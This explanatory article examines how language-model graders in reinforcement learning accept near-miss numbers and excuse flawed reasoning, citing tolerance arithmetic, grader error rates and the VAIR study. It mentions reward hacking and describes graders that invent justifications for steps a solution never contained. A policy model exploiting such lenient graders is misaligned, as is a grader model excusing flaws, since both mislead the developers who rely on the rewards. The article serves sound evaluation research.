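# How Language-Model Graders Accept Near-Miss Numbers and Excuse Wrong Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning

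## How models grade answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. For a mathematics problem, a grader usually determines the score by comparing the model's final answer with a stored reference answer. The grader may be a short program or a second language model. A language model can recognise correct answers that a program would reject, but it can also accept numbers that are merely close to the right one and excuse faulty reasoning.

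### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a question and its reference answer. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training then updates the policy's parameters to make the well-rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

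The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized this method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason from such rewards without first being trained on worked examples written by people. Each training step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the run of 10,400 steps produced more than five million answers, far too many for people to grade. Over the run, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are numbers.

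DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward (μ), divided by the group's standard deviation (σ), a measure of how widely the rewards vary. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be +3.87. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points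 out, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, and some developers omit this step for that reason. When all 16 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

The formula uses no information about the answers except the grader's rewards. If the grader mistakenly gives a reward of 1 to one of the twelve wrong answers in the first example, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.48, and the update reinforces it along with the four correct answers.

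### Checking by rule

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the policy's text, converts it to a standard form, and compares it with the reference answer. To make extraction easy, DeepSeek required the policy to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box. DeepSeek chose rules over learned graders because it had observed that learned graders are prone to reward hacking, in which a policy gets the reward without doing the task.

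Rule-based checkers can reject a correct answer because it takes a form that nobody wrote a rule for. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the examples of 0.5π against 90°, and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, had language models answer them, and labelled the answers with GPT-4o, whose labels they checked against human judgement on 1,000 cases. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on answers from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four sets. They also missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare by rule.

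Checkers sometimes reject correct answers over trivial differences in formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote reference answers into forms certain to be equal to the originals, so every rejection was an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checker set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, depending on the set-up. A trailing full stop or a line break was enough to cause a rejection.

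Rule-based checkers do even worse when the answer is not a number. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 human-labelled answers, half right and half wrong, divided evenly among four types. The rule-based checker Math-Verify correctly graded 83.6% of the numerical answers, 72% of the algebraic expressions, 19.4% of the multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of the free-text answers. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%, so answers that the program could not parse were presumably counted as mistakes. The language model Qwen3-32B, prompted to grade the same answers, scored above 92% on all four types.

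These results explain why developers moved from rules to models, though the benefit varies with the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with each type of grader. The choice of grader made little difference on a training set of mostly numerical and other simple answers, but a large difference on one with complex mathematical objects as answers. A common compromise is to run the rules first and use a model only when they reject an answer. *TinyV* (2025) does this with a small language model, and Huang and colleagues tested a similar hybrid.

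### Graders that are language models

A discriminative grader is a language model that outputs only a score or a class. Developers typically train it on solutions labelled right or wrong to output a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct. A generative grader writes its verdict as text and may work through the solution first. Developers either prompt an ordinary language model to do this, which is known as "LLM-as-a-judge", or train a model specially for grading.

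*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) made an early argument for generative graders. Its grader writes out a check of the solution, then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of the word "Yes", averaged over 32 separate checks. In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 a month and a bundle of two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off. The solution being graded misses the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and gives his savings as $42 instead of $34. A discriminative grader scored this solution 0.999, while the generative grader checked it line by line, worked out the $16 price, and scored it 0.0015.

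Written reasoning can therefore expose an error that a bare score misses. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their method, and they used the grader to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. On a harder algebra problem, the same generative grader found the faulty step but still gave a score of 0.438, a much less decisive rejection. ByteDance's model report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes a similar contrast from practice. A plain model grader rejected a formula, but a second grader, which reasons before it decides, accepted it after substituting *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 and comparing the values with the reference.

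Graders also differ in whether they see the reference answer. Without it, a grader must in effect solve the problem itself, and Yan and colleagues found that removing the reference lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 90% to 74%. A grader that has the reference must still judge whether two answers are equivalent. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict rule-based checker rejected a correct list of four number pairs because the policy had put each pair in its own box. OpenAI's o3 accepted that list, but elsewhere it also gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct.

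All these graders can give one reward for a whole answer. A process reward model instead gives a reward at the end of each step in the working. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish these step-level rewards from outcome-level ones. The reason to score each step is that a model can reach a right answer through wrong working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) counted how many AIME problems a policy solved at least once in a given number of attempts, first checking only the final answer and then checking both the answer and the reasoning. The second count was significantly lower and levelled off as the number of attempts approached 64.

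Checking steps is harder than checking answers. In a standard test, the grader is given a solution and must find the first incorrect step, if there is one. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the instruction can shift ordinary reasoning models' scores on this test by three or four points. Sometimes the model tries to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution it was given.

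### False positives and false negatives

A grader that says yes or no can be wrong in two ways.

| | Grader accepts (reward 1) | Grader rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | true positive | false negative |
| **Answer is wrong** | false positive | true negative |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A grader can have a low false-positive rate and still have a high false-negative rate. The developer decides what counts as correct. If the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

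*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Generative graders mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On the same problems, a model grader accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. If a policy got a quarter of its answers right, about 55% of the answers that grader rewarded would be wrong.

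Yan and colleagues also noticed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers. They collected cases where five strong graders split three to two, and 709 of the final 1,000 answers were wrong. This proportion is weaker evidence than the MATH-500 figures because it also depends on how often the models that wrote the answers were wrong.

Not every model grader is lenient. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested AceMath-7B-RM, an Nvidia grader that outputs a score, on grade-school word problems. It accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Given the same policy as before, about 9% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. The researchers made the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones, and these errors may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. They also had to set a threshold to turn the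 continuous score into a yes or no, and a lower threshold would have made the grader more lenient. A second score-based grader, tested the same way, accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader errs by being too lenient or too strict depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. Programs can also be too lenient. The usual grader for programming tasks is a set of automatic tests, and incorrect code often passes because the tests cover too little.

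### Two ways of being too lenient

A false-positive rate is an average over all wrong answers, so it does not show which ones the grader accepts. If the grader tends to accept wrong answers that share some property, the policy can learn to produce answers with that property, which makes these errors more dangerous in training than random ones. Two such patterns are numerical leniency and rationalisation.

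Numerical leniency is the acceptance of a near-miss answer, a wrong number that lies close to the reference. For example:

> Reference answer: 14.3. Policy's answer: 14.0.
> Grader's verdict: correct, since the small difference is due to rounding.

Nothing in the question allowed for rounding, and 14.3 to one decimal place is still 14.3.

Rationalisation is the invention of a justification for a step that the solution does not justify. For example:

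A policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The grader marks the solution valid because dividing the top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4.

The division by 16 is sound, but it is the grader's own contribution. Crossing out matching digits would also turn 13/34 into 1/4.

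## How near-miss numbers come to be accepted

A grader that accepts 14.0 when the correct answer is 14.3, for example, can justify this by saying that the numbers are close and that the difference may be due to rounding. Whether these two numbers count as close depends on the definition of "close".

### Tolerance and rounding

The simplest rule sets an absolute tolerance, which is a fixed distance from the reference answer. For a reference *r*, an answer *a* and a tolerance ε, a checker accepts the answer when

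$$|a - r| \le \varepsilon$$

A relative tolerance *t* is a fraction of the reference, so it allows larger errors on larger numbers:

$$|a - r| \le t\,|r|$$

The answer 14.0 differs from 14.3 by 0.3, which is about 2.1% of 14.3. A grader with a relative tolerance of 5% would therefore accept 14.0, but one with a tolerance of 1% would reject it.

| Rule | Range it allows for a reference of 14.3 | Verdict on 14.0 |
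|---|---|---|
| Absolute tolerance of 0.5 | 13.8 to 14.8 | accept |
| Absolute tolerance of 0.05 | 14.25 to 14.35 | reject |
| Relative tolerance of 5% | 13.585 to 15.015 | accept |
| Relative tolerance of 1% | 14.157 to 14.443 | reject |

Another test is whether both numbers could be rounded from the same value. A number rounded to one decimal place stands for any value within 0.05 of it, so 14.3 covers 14.25 to 14.35 and 14.0 covers 13.95 to 14.05. These ranges do not overlap, so no value rounds to both. The whole number 14 covers 13.5 to 14.5, which includes the entire range of 14.3, so 14 could be 14.3 rounded to a whole number.

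The answers 14 and 14.0 differ in their significant figures, the digits of a number counted from the first one that is not zero. Both 14.3 and 14.0 have three, while 14 has two. Many programs lose this distinction when they convert text to a number, because 14.0 and 14 become identical. An answer of 14 is compatible with 14.3, but it doesn't show that the policy calculated correctly, because a policy that wrongly calculated 13.6 would also round it to 14. If a question needs more precision, its wording has to specify it.

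The relative error allowed by rounding to a set number of significant figures varies with the number being rounded. Rounding to three figures changes a number by at most 0.5% if it is close to 1.00, but by at most 0.05% if it is close to 9.99. For 14.3 the limit is 0.35%. A 1% tolerance is therefore looser than three-figure rounding for any reference answer, and a 5% tolerance is at least as loose as two-figure rounding.

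A relative tolerance also depends on where the scale starts. Temperatures of 14.3°C and 14.0°C differ by 2.1%, but in kelvin they are 287.45 and 287.15, which differ by only 0.1%. A 1% tolerance would therefore reject the answer in Celsius and accept it in kelvin. Percentages can also mislead with probabilities. A success probability of 0.99 is within 1% of 0.999, but it means ten times as many failures. When the reference is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only zero.

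### When the number does not settle the matter

Suppose the policy has to calculate the weight of a 1.43 kg object. Weight is mass multiplied by the strength of gravity, *g*, which school problems often set at 10 or 9.8 metres per second squared. The weight is 14.3 newtons with *g* = 10, and 14.0 newtons to three significant figures with *g* = 9.8. An answer of 14.0 is wrong if the question specifies *g* = 10, but it is reasonable if the question gives no value, and a grader that rejects it then is too strict.

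A policy can also get exactly 14.0 by using *g* = 10 but rounding the mass to 1.4 kg before multiplying. The difference from 14.3 is then due to rounding, which matches the lenient grader's assumption, but the answer is still wrong because the policy rounded too early. An arithmetic slip could produce 14.0 as well. No tolerance on the final number can distinguish these cases, so the grader has to check the assumptions in the question and the steps the policy took.

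A case in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) seems to have the same structure. Five language models marked physics answers written by an older model, GPT-3.5. One question asked how much water a man evaporates if he loses half of his daily 3,000 kcal that way. GPT-3.5 answered 2.76 kg, about 6.6% more than the reference answer of 2.59 kg. All five models gave this answer full marks when they marked it without the reference answer, but the human markers gave it zero.

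The gap may come from the choice of constant. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.42 megajoules at body temperature and 2.26 at boiling point. Dividing 1,500 kcal by these figures gives 2.59 kg and 2.78 kg, so GPT-3.5 may have used a value for boiling water and done the rest more or less correctly. The answer is still wrong, because people sweat at body temperature, but a reader can't tell from the final number alone what caused the error.

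### Off-by-one answers

Whole-number answers often leave no room for rounding, because a count or a year is either right or wrong. A relative tolerance still accepts some wrong ones. If the reference is a positive integer *n* and the policy answers *n* + 1 or *n* − 1, the difference is 1. A relative tolerance *t* accepts the answer when

$$1 \le t\,n, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n \ge \frac{1}{t}$$

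A 5% tolerance accepts off-by-one answers once the reference answer reaches 20, a 1% tolerance once it reaches 100, and a 0.1% tolerance once it reaches 1,000. In general, a tolerance of *t* accepts an answer that is off by *k* once the reference reaches *k*/*t*. Testers can look for such a threshold in a real checker by giving it off-by-one answers to problems with larger and larger reference answers.

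The number of wrong integers that pass grows with the reference. Rounding *tn* down gives the number accepted on each side of the reference, and the total is twice that. For a reference of 191, a 1% tolerance accepts two wrong answers, 190 and 192, while a 5% tolerance accepts 18, ranging from 182 to 200.

Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a grader with a 1% tolerance would accept an off-by-one error for nine-tenths of the possible answers. These errors matter in counting problems, where an answer that is one too high often means that the policy counted a case twice or included one it shouldn't have. The problem is clearest with dates. If the reference is 1998, a 1% tolerance allows every year from 1979 to 2017.

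### Prompts that give no tolerance

A model grader usually does not use a formula to compare numbers. If the developer has not specified a tolerance, the grader has to use its own standard for how close an answer must be.

That standard can be very loose. In *NTDH*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate the emotions in tweets. One task was to rate the intensity of an emotion, such as anger, from 0 to 1, and another was to rate valence (how negative or positive a tweet is) from −1 to 1. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the human rating. An absolute tolerance suits valence ratings because they can be close to zero, where a relative tolerance would allow almost no error.

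The researchers started from an existing method for producing worked examples, in which a model grader decided whether each answer was consistent with the reference. The grader's prompt did not specify the scale or a tolerance. Of the answers outside the tolerance, the grader accepted 62.7% of intensity ratings and 47.5% of valence ratings.

These rates are more serious because most first attempts were outside the tolerance. The model that wrote the worked examples got 371 of 3,551 intensity ratings (about 10%) right on its first attempt. If the grader accepted 62.7% of the wrong first attempts and every correct one, about 84% of the first attempts it accepted would be wrong.

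Zhu and colleagues blame the prompt, and note that a grader without a stated tolerance might also reject 0.55 when the reference is 0.56. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt, because it compares the model grader with a program that computes the difference, rather than with the same grader given the tolerance. The paper does not name the grader or report how far off the accepted answers were. A rating of 0.50 is outside the tolerance for a reference of 0.56, but a person who did not know the limit might reasonably call the two consistent.

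In this study, the grader selected worked examples for a model to imitate in supervised training. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a program applied the 0.05 tolerance and set the reward. The study is therefore evidence about how a model grades numbers, but not about how a policy learns from the grader's mistakes.

A grader whose prompt sets no tolerance is not always lenient. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used GPT-5 in *KCSAT-ML* to grade answers to mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. The prompt asked only whether the predicted answer matched the correct one. For the 227 problems with whole-number answers, they compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of a program that required an exact match. The program extracted a final answer from 70,431 of the 95,072 responses, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 99.31% of those. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the program rejected,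 and rejected 132 that the program accepted.

Most of the 483 disagreements were probably errors by the program. In 463 of them, it had inferred the final answer from a phrase or the last line, typically picking up an intermediate number. When the answer was in a box or was the entire response, the grader and the program disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses. Results on this measure were almost identical for answers written with and without extended reasoning.

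These figures suggest that the grader was rarely lenient about numbers. If only 1% of the 44,982 answers were near misses, and the grader had accepted one in all 20 disagreements, it would still have accepted fewer than 5% of the near misses. Near misses may have been rarer than that, since wrong answers to these problems can be far from the reference. For a problem whose answer was 191, for example, one model answered 13. Qwen3-32B's high accuracy on the numerical answers in Yan and colleagues' benchmark is further evidence against numerical leniency.

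The type of answer may explain why the emotion ratings and the exam problems gave such different results. A whole-number answer to a mathematics problem clearly has to match exactly, but there is no familiar standard for how close an answer must be to an emotion rating of 0.562. Zhu and colleagues' other tasks support this explanation, because the same grader made fewer errors of this kind when the answer was a whole-number class from −3 to 3 or a set of emotions. The explanation is still a conjecture, since the tasks differed in other ways. Only 11 of the 339 exam problems in Park and colleagues' main set had decimal answers, for which rounding matters most, and the comparison with the program excluded those 11.

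Some prompts mention rounding without setting a numerical limit, for example by telling the grader to allow "reasonable rounding". Such a prompt could be worse than one that does not mention rounding, because the grader can use the instruction to excuse any small difference. This is also a conjecture, since neither of the prompts just described contained such an instruction.

### Tolerances that the grader does not apply

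Even when the prompt specifies a tolerance, a model grader may not apply it as a numerical limit. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, 92 of which required calculations. The main grader was phi4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. It graded every answer except those to 62 yes-or-no questions, which a program checked. Its prompt told it to accept differences in format and rounding within 1% of the reference. Pall then had it grade the same answers with a tolerance of 0.1%, and again with no allowance for rounding.

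The choice of tolerance changed the ranking. Seven of the twelve models moved four or more places across the three versions. Llama 3.3 70B was third when the prompt allowed no rounding and tenth when it allowed 1%, while GPT-OSS 20B fell from first to sixth. Pall concludes that a benchmark should present its tolerance as one choice among several defensible ones.

The direction of the changes also suggests that the tolerances did not work as numerical limits. Any answer that matches the reference exactly is also within 1% of it, so a grader that applied the limits would accept at least as many answers at 1% as with no rounding. Yet eleven of the twelve models scored lower at 1%, and the average score fell from 93.8% to 92.1%. Llama 3.3 70B had 23 fewer answers marked correct.

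Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Pall ran the grader at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable word. The new wording probably changed the verdicts in some way unrelated to the size of the numerical difference, and may even have affected questions that involved no calculation.

A stronger grader might follow the instruction better. Pall compared phi4-mini with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reviewed the answers where they disagreed. Of the 68 disputed answers to calculation questions, Pall sided with Gemini on 44 and with phi4-mini on 24.

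Programs can also accept near misses when they compare numbers as text. The rule-based checker in the same study accepts an answer if its text is at least 72% similar to the reference. "Rs. 14.0 crore" and "Rs. 14.3 crore" (a crore is ten million) are more than 90% similar because only one character differs, so the checker would accept one in place of the other, although this step is meant to forgive differences in wording.

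### Judging by plausibility

A grader without a reference can accept a number because it looks reasonable, without working out the correct one. The strongest evidence comes from Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. In its main test of reference answers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 each marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. They marked first without a solution and then with the correct one. Three people also marked every answer, and their majority mark was the standard.

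The researchers then looked for extreme disagreements, in which all five models gave full marks to an answer that people had given zero, or the reverse.

| | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| All five models give full marks, people give zero | 13 | 2 |
| All five models give zero, people give full marks | 9 | 12 |

All 13 wrong answers that the models accepted when grading without the solution were short numerical answers worth one mark, with suitable units and notation. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models judged by appearance and did not check the calculation. Some errors were large. For the force on the bottom of a swimming pool, GPT-3.5 gave about 4.2 million newtons, when the correct answer was 28 million. A reader with no strong expectation about a number's size can therefore accept it as plausible even when it is far from the reference.

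Giving the models the solution cut these cases by 85%, from 13 to 2. This fits the researchers' explanation, because a model that has the correct number can check a plausible answer against it. But the prompt that included the solution also told the models to be strict about what earned credit, so the solution may not account for all of the improvement. The stricter wording might also help explain why the number of correct answers that all five models rejected rose from 9 to 12, although a change of three cases is small.

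The researchers asked the models to return only a mark, so it is also uncertain why the models accepted any particular answer. In a small trial, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason in writing before marking reduced its average error. A related model that always reasons before answering showed no comparable improvement and sometimes did worse.

The graders still accepted two wrong answers when they had the solution. One was a vague description of an experiment, and the other was a near miss. The reference was a force of 5.76 × 10³ newtons, and GPT-3.5 gave about 5,882. That is 2.1% too high, the same relative difference as between 14.0 and 14.3. The difference was not due to rounding, because GPT-3.5 had calculated the force on the wrong surface. All five models gave the answer full marks even though they had the correct number. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that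 graders can accept a near miss even with a reference and an instruction to be strict.

The same models were sometimes too strict about numbers. One question asked how many yards longer a 100-metre field is than a 100-yard one. The reference answer was 9.4, and GPT-3.5 gave 9.361, which is more precise and rounds to 9.4. All five models gave it zero. Across the two questions, they accepted an answer that was off by 2.1% and rejected a correct one within 0.5% of the reference, so they were inconsistent about how close an answer had to be rather than simply too tolerant.

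Grading is difficult partly because a reference answer doesn't show how much precision the question requires. Another question asked for an estimate of how many books a library could hold, and its reference was 6 × 10⁵. Any answer of roughly that size should be marked correct, whereas a reference of 5.76 × 10³ suggests that the answer needs three significant figures. The number of digits is only a clue to the required precision. The three human markers had the same problem because they too saw only the question and the reference, not the official marking scheme. All three agreed on 76.7% of the answers.

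The models also relied heavily on the reference solution. When Yeadon and colleagues replaced it with a false one, for example by doubling the main number or changing its sign, the average error of the models' combined marks rose to 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% with no solution and 8% with the correct one. A grader that relies this heavily on the reference is unlikely to detect that a stored answer of 14.3 depends on *g* = 10. It may reject a legitimate 14.0, or accept it without determining whether the difference comes from the value of *g* or from a mistake.

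Working that looks sound can also lead a grader to accept a wrong number. Before using phi4-mini, Pall tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader and checked 28 of its verdicts by hand. Three were wrong, and in each, Gemini accepted a wrong result after the answering model had reasoned correctly for part of the calculation. One accepted answer was 19,000 crore rupees when the reference was 33,000 crore, which is far from a near miss. Three errors are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a grader may give credit for the method when its task is to judge the result.

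### Second looks at rejected answers

Developers commonly run rule-based graders first and have a model review only the rejected answers. If the rules require an exact match, every near miss goes to the model, which can only overturn rejections. Even a model that errs equally often in both directions then makes grading more lenient, because only its wrongful acceptances change the result.

In Pall's results, the rule-based checker rejected 99 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, not counting the yes-or-no questions, and phi4-mini accepted 93 of them on review. Accepting every answer that passed either check moved the DeepSeek model from last place to joint first.

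Many of the 93 were probably correct answers in an unexpected format, but not all. Pall reviewed 14 of the 99, all of them answers on which phi4-mini and Gemini had disagreed. Phi4-mini had accepted 10 of these, and Pall judged 7 of those 10 wrong. Because these were disputed cases, the error rate among all 93 is probably much lower.

Some developers let a model grader recheck rejected answers when they evaluate a model but not when they train one. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a physics benchmark whose rule-based checker has a separate rule for each of nine answer types, including numbers, equations and intervals. They also send rejected answers to a model grader when they compute benchmark scores, but they use only the rules when the checker supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, to prevent reward hacking. This precaution does not measure how much harm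 the model grader would cause in training.

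## How a correct final answer leads graders to excuse bad reasoning

Carefully comparing a final answer with the reference can expose a near-miss number, but not faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. The correct answer may even mislead the grader, because it is some evidence that the steps behind it were sound. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to be misled in this way answer confirmation bias, and introduces a dataset to measure it. The bias matters only when the reward is meant to reflect the reasoning as well as the answer.

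### Right answers with faulty working

A grader can miss an error because the problem is too hard for it. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues chose problems that current models solve almost perfectly, drawn from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, MATH, a set of competition problems, and ProcessBench, a newer collection of model-written solutions. They then produced 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, and named the dataset VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It contains four kinds of flaw.

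| Flaw | What is wrong with the solution | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | It uses a fact that the question does not give | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | The steps are right but in an illogical order | 259 |
| Missing step | It leaves out a necessary step | 228 |
| Circular argument | It asserts the answer instead of deriving it | 256 |

In the grading instructions' example of a missing premise, the question is only how many students are catching up on homework, but the solution assumes a class of 24. The correct response is that the question doesn't give enough information to answer it. For the circular arguments, the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to hide the lack of logic behind confident academic language. In their sample solution to 3*x* − 5 = 7, *x* must be 4 "to maintain algebraic harmony".

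Two control sets use 861 of the same problems. The first pairs them with their original, sound solutions to catch any grader that rejects everything, since such a grader would get a perfect score on VAIR. The second pairs them with solutions in which both the reasoning and the final answer are wrong, to test whether a grader can detect errors at all.

The graders marked each solution from 0 to 3 without seeing a reference answer, and only a 3 counted as acceptance. Their instructions were to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning and included an example solution with shuffled steps that earned a 1.

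### How often graders missed the flaws

GPT-5 detected the flaw in 51.6% of the VAIR solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 in 53.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected it in 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate at 83.4%. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, detected it in only 25.2%.

The same models did well on both controls, giving full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the sound solutions and to at most 2.6% of those with wrong answers. General leniency therefore can't explain the low scores on VAIR, because a grader that was only generally lenient would also have accepted many of the wrong-answer solutions. Other research has found such leniency. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports that models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. They also tend to miss small, local errors in solutions that are nearly right, and are often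 less accurate at checking a task than at solving it.

Comparison with the wrong-answer control does not prove that the correct answers caused the failures, because the two sets differ in other ways. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the wrong-answer solutions, so graders might have recognised its style. Sun and colleagues checked this by having Gemini imitate the original solutions in 240 new cases. Five models still detected 88.8% to 99.6% of the errors, so style explains little of the difference.

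The kind of error may explain more. The wrong-answer solutions contain ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or a misread question, which may be easier to notice than a missing step. Results from process reward models support this. Sun and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions, but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. On the wrong-answer solutions, its average score typically fell below 0.5 before the midpoint, when the model had not yet read the final answer, so the final answer can't have revealed those errors.

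The same grader caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that process reward models may give too little weight to earlier steps, so a step can look valid without support from the steps before it. They also suspect the training labels, which developers often generate automatically by having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap as it continues, so the faulty step gets a good label. The right answer would then bias the grader through its training data. The researchers did not test either explanation.

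### How people compare

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 adults in the United States, who each solved three problems and graded three solutions of each type. They used the same marking scale and examples as the models, and earned a bonus for each correct response. They detected 74.5% of the VAIR flaws, far more than GPT-5 but fewer than Claude Fable 5.

People also found these solutions harder to grade than either control, so a correct answer seems to make flaws harder for them to spot. Their accuracy was near chance on missing steps. The comparison with the models is approximate, because the participants saw grade-school problems, while the models' overall scores include competition problems.

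The researchers put more weight on the gap between solving and grading. People were only 6% worse at grading than at solving, whereas models solved nearly every problem but missed many flaws when grading. But the gap depends on both skills, and the human gap is small partly because people also made mistakes when solving the problems. Claude Fable 5 grades better than people do, yet its gap is larger.

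### When the flaw is obvious

Models rarely miss a flaw that is blatant enough. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked models which of two answers to the same question was better. Both answers reached the same result, but one was clearer. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in the clearer answer with nonsense and kept its conclusion. In one case, the price of a magazine depended on "the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale".

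A good grader should now prefer the other answer. Five models from 2026 changed their verdict in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with 62% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The absurdity of the reasoning probably helped, and the format may have too, because the two answers had the same result and the grader had to find some other difference. A grader that sees one solution at a time can stop once it has confirmed the result.

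### What the graders wrote

Sun and colleagues then examined the reasoning that the graders wrote before giving a mark. Some graders followed the student's solution line by line, while others solved the problem themselves and compared answers. Solving the problem first is natural when it is easy. *Variation in Verification*, which tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, found that graders recognise correct responses more easily on easy problems. But two people can reach the same answer by different routes, so a matching answer doesn't show that the student's steps are valid.

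The researchers also sorted the graders' responses to the flaw into three types. In blind endorsement, the grader misses the flaw completely. In forced rationalisation, it detects something odd but invents a reason to accept it. In strict rejection, it identifies the flaw and lowers the mark.

One problem concerns Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip. His first stop is after 20 miles and his second is 15 miles before the end, and the question asks how far he rode between them. The student's solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the correct answer of 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the solution did not mention the 15 miles, but that the student must have "internally used" this information to calculate 40 − 15 = 25. It called the omission minor and gave full marks.

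The calculation is correct, but DeepSeek-R1 supplied it, so the grader was marking a repaired version of the solution. GPT-6 Astra did much the same with a problem about matchbox cars, crediting the student with an equation the student had never written.

The boundary between blind endorsement and forced rationalisation is not always clear. In another problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the student adds up the hours for Monday to Thursday before working out what they are. GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself, confirmed the student's answer of 19 hours, and gave full marks. It called the steps "somewhat scrambled" but found no real logical flaw. Sun and colleagues present this as blind endorsement, but by their own definitions it looks more like forced rationalisation, because GPT-5.4 identified the disorder and excused it.

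Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned these labels across the whole dataset. To check them, the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and their labels matched the model's on 73% of the ways of working and 75% of the behaviours. The researchers labelled 65 examples as strict rejections, but Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 17 of these as one of the two failures, so its counts may overstate how often graders endorse or excuse a flaw. The researchers labelled only 12 examples as forced rationalisations, too few to measure how accurately the model recognises them. The graders' marks don't depend on these labels, so the evidence that graders miss the flaws is stronger than the evidence about how they miss them.

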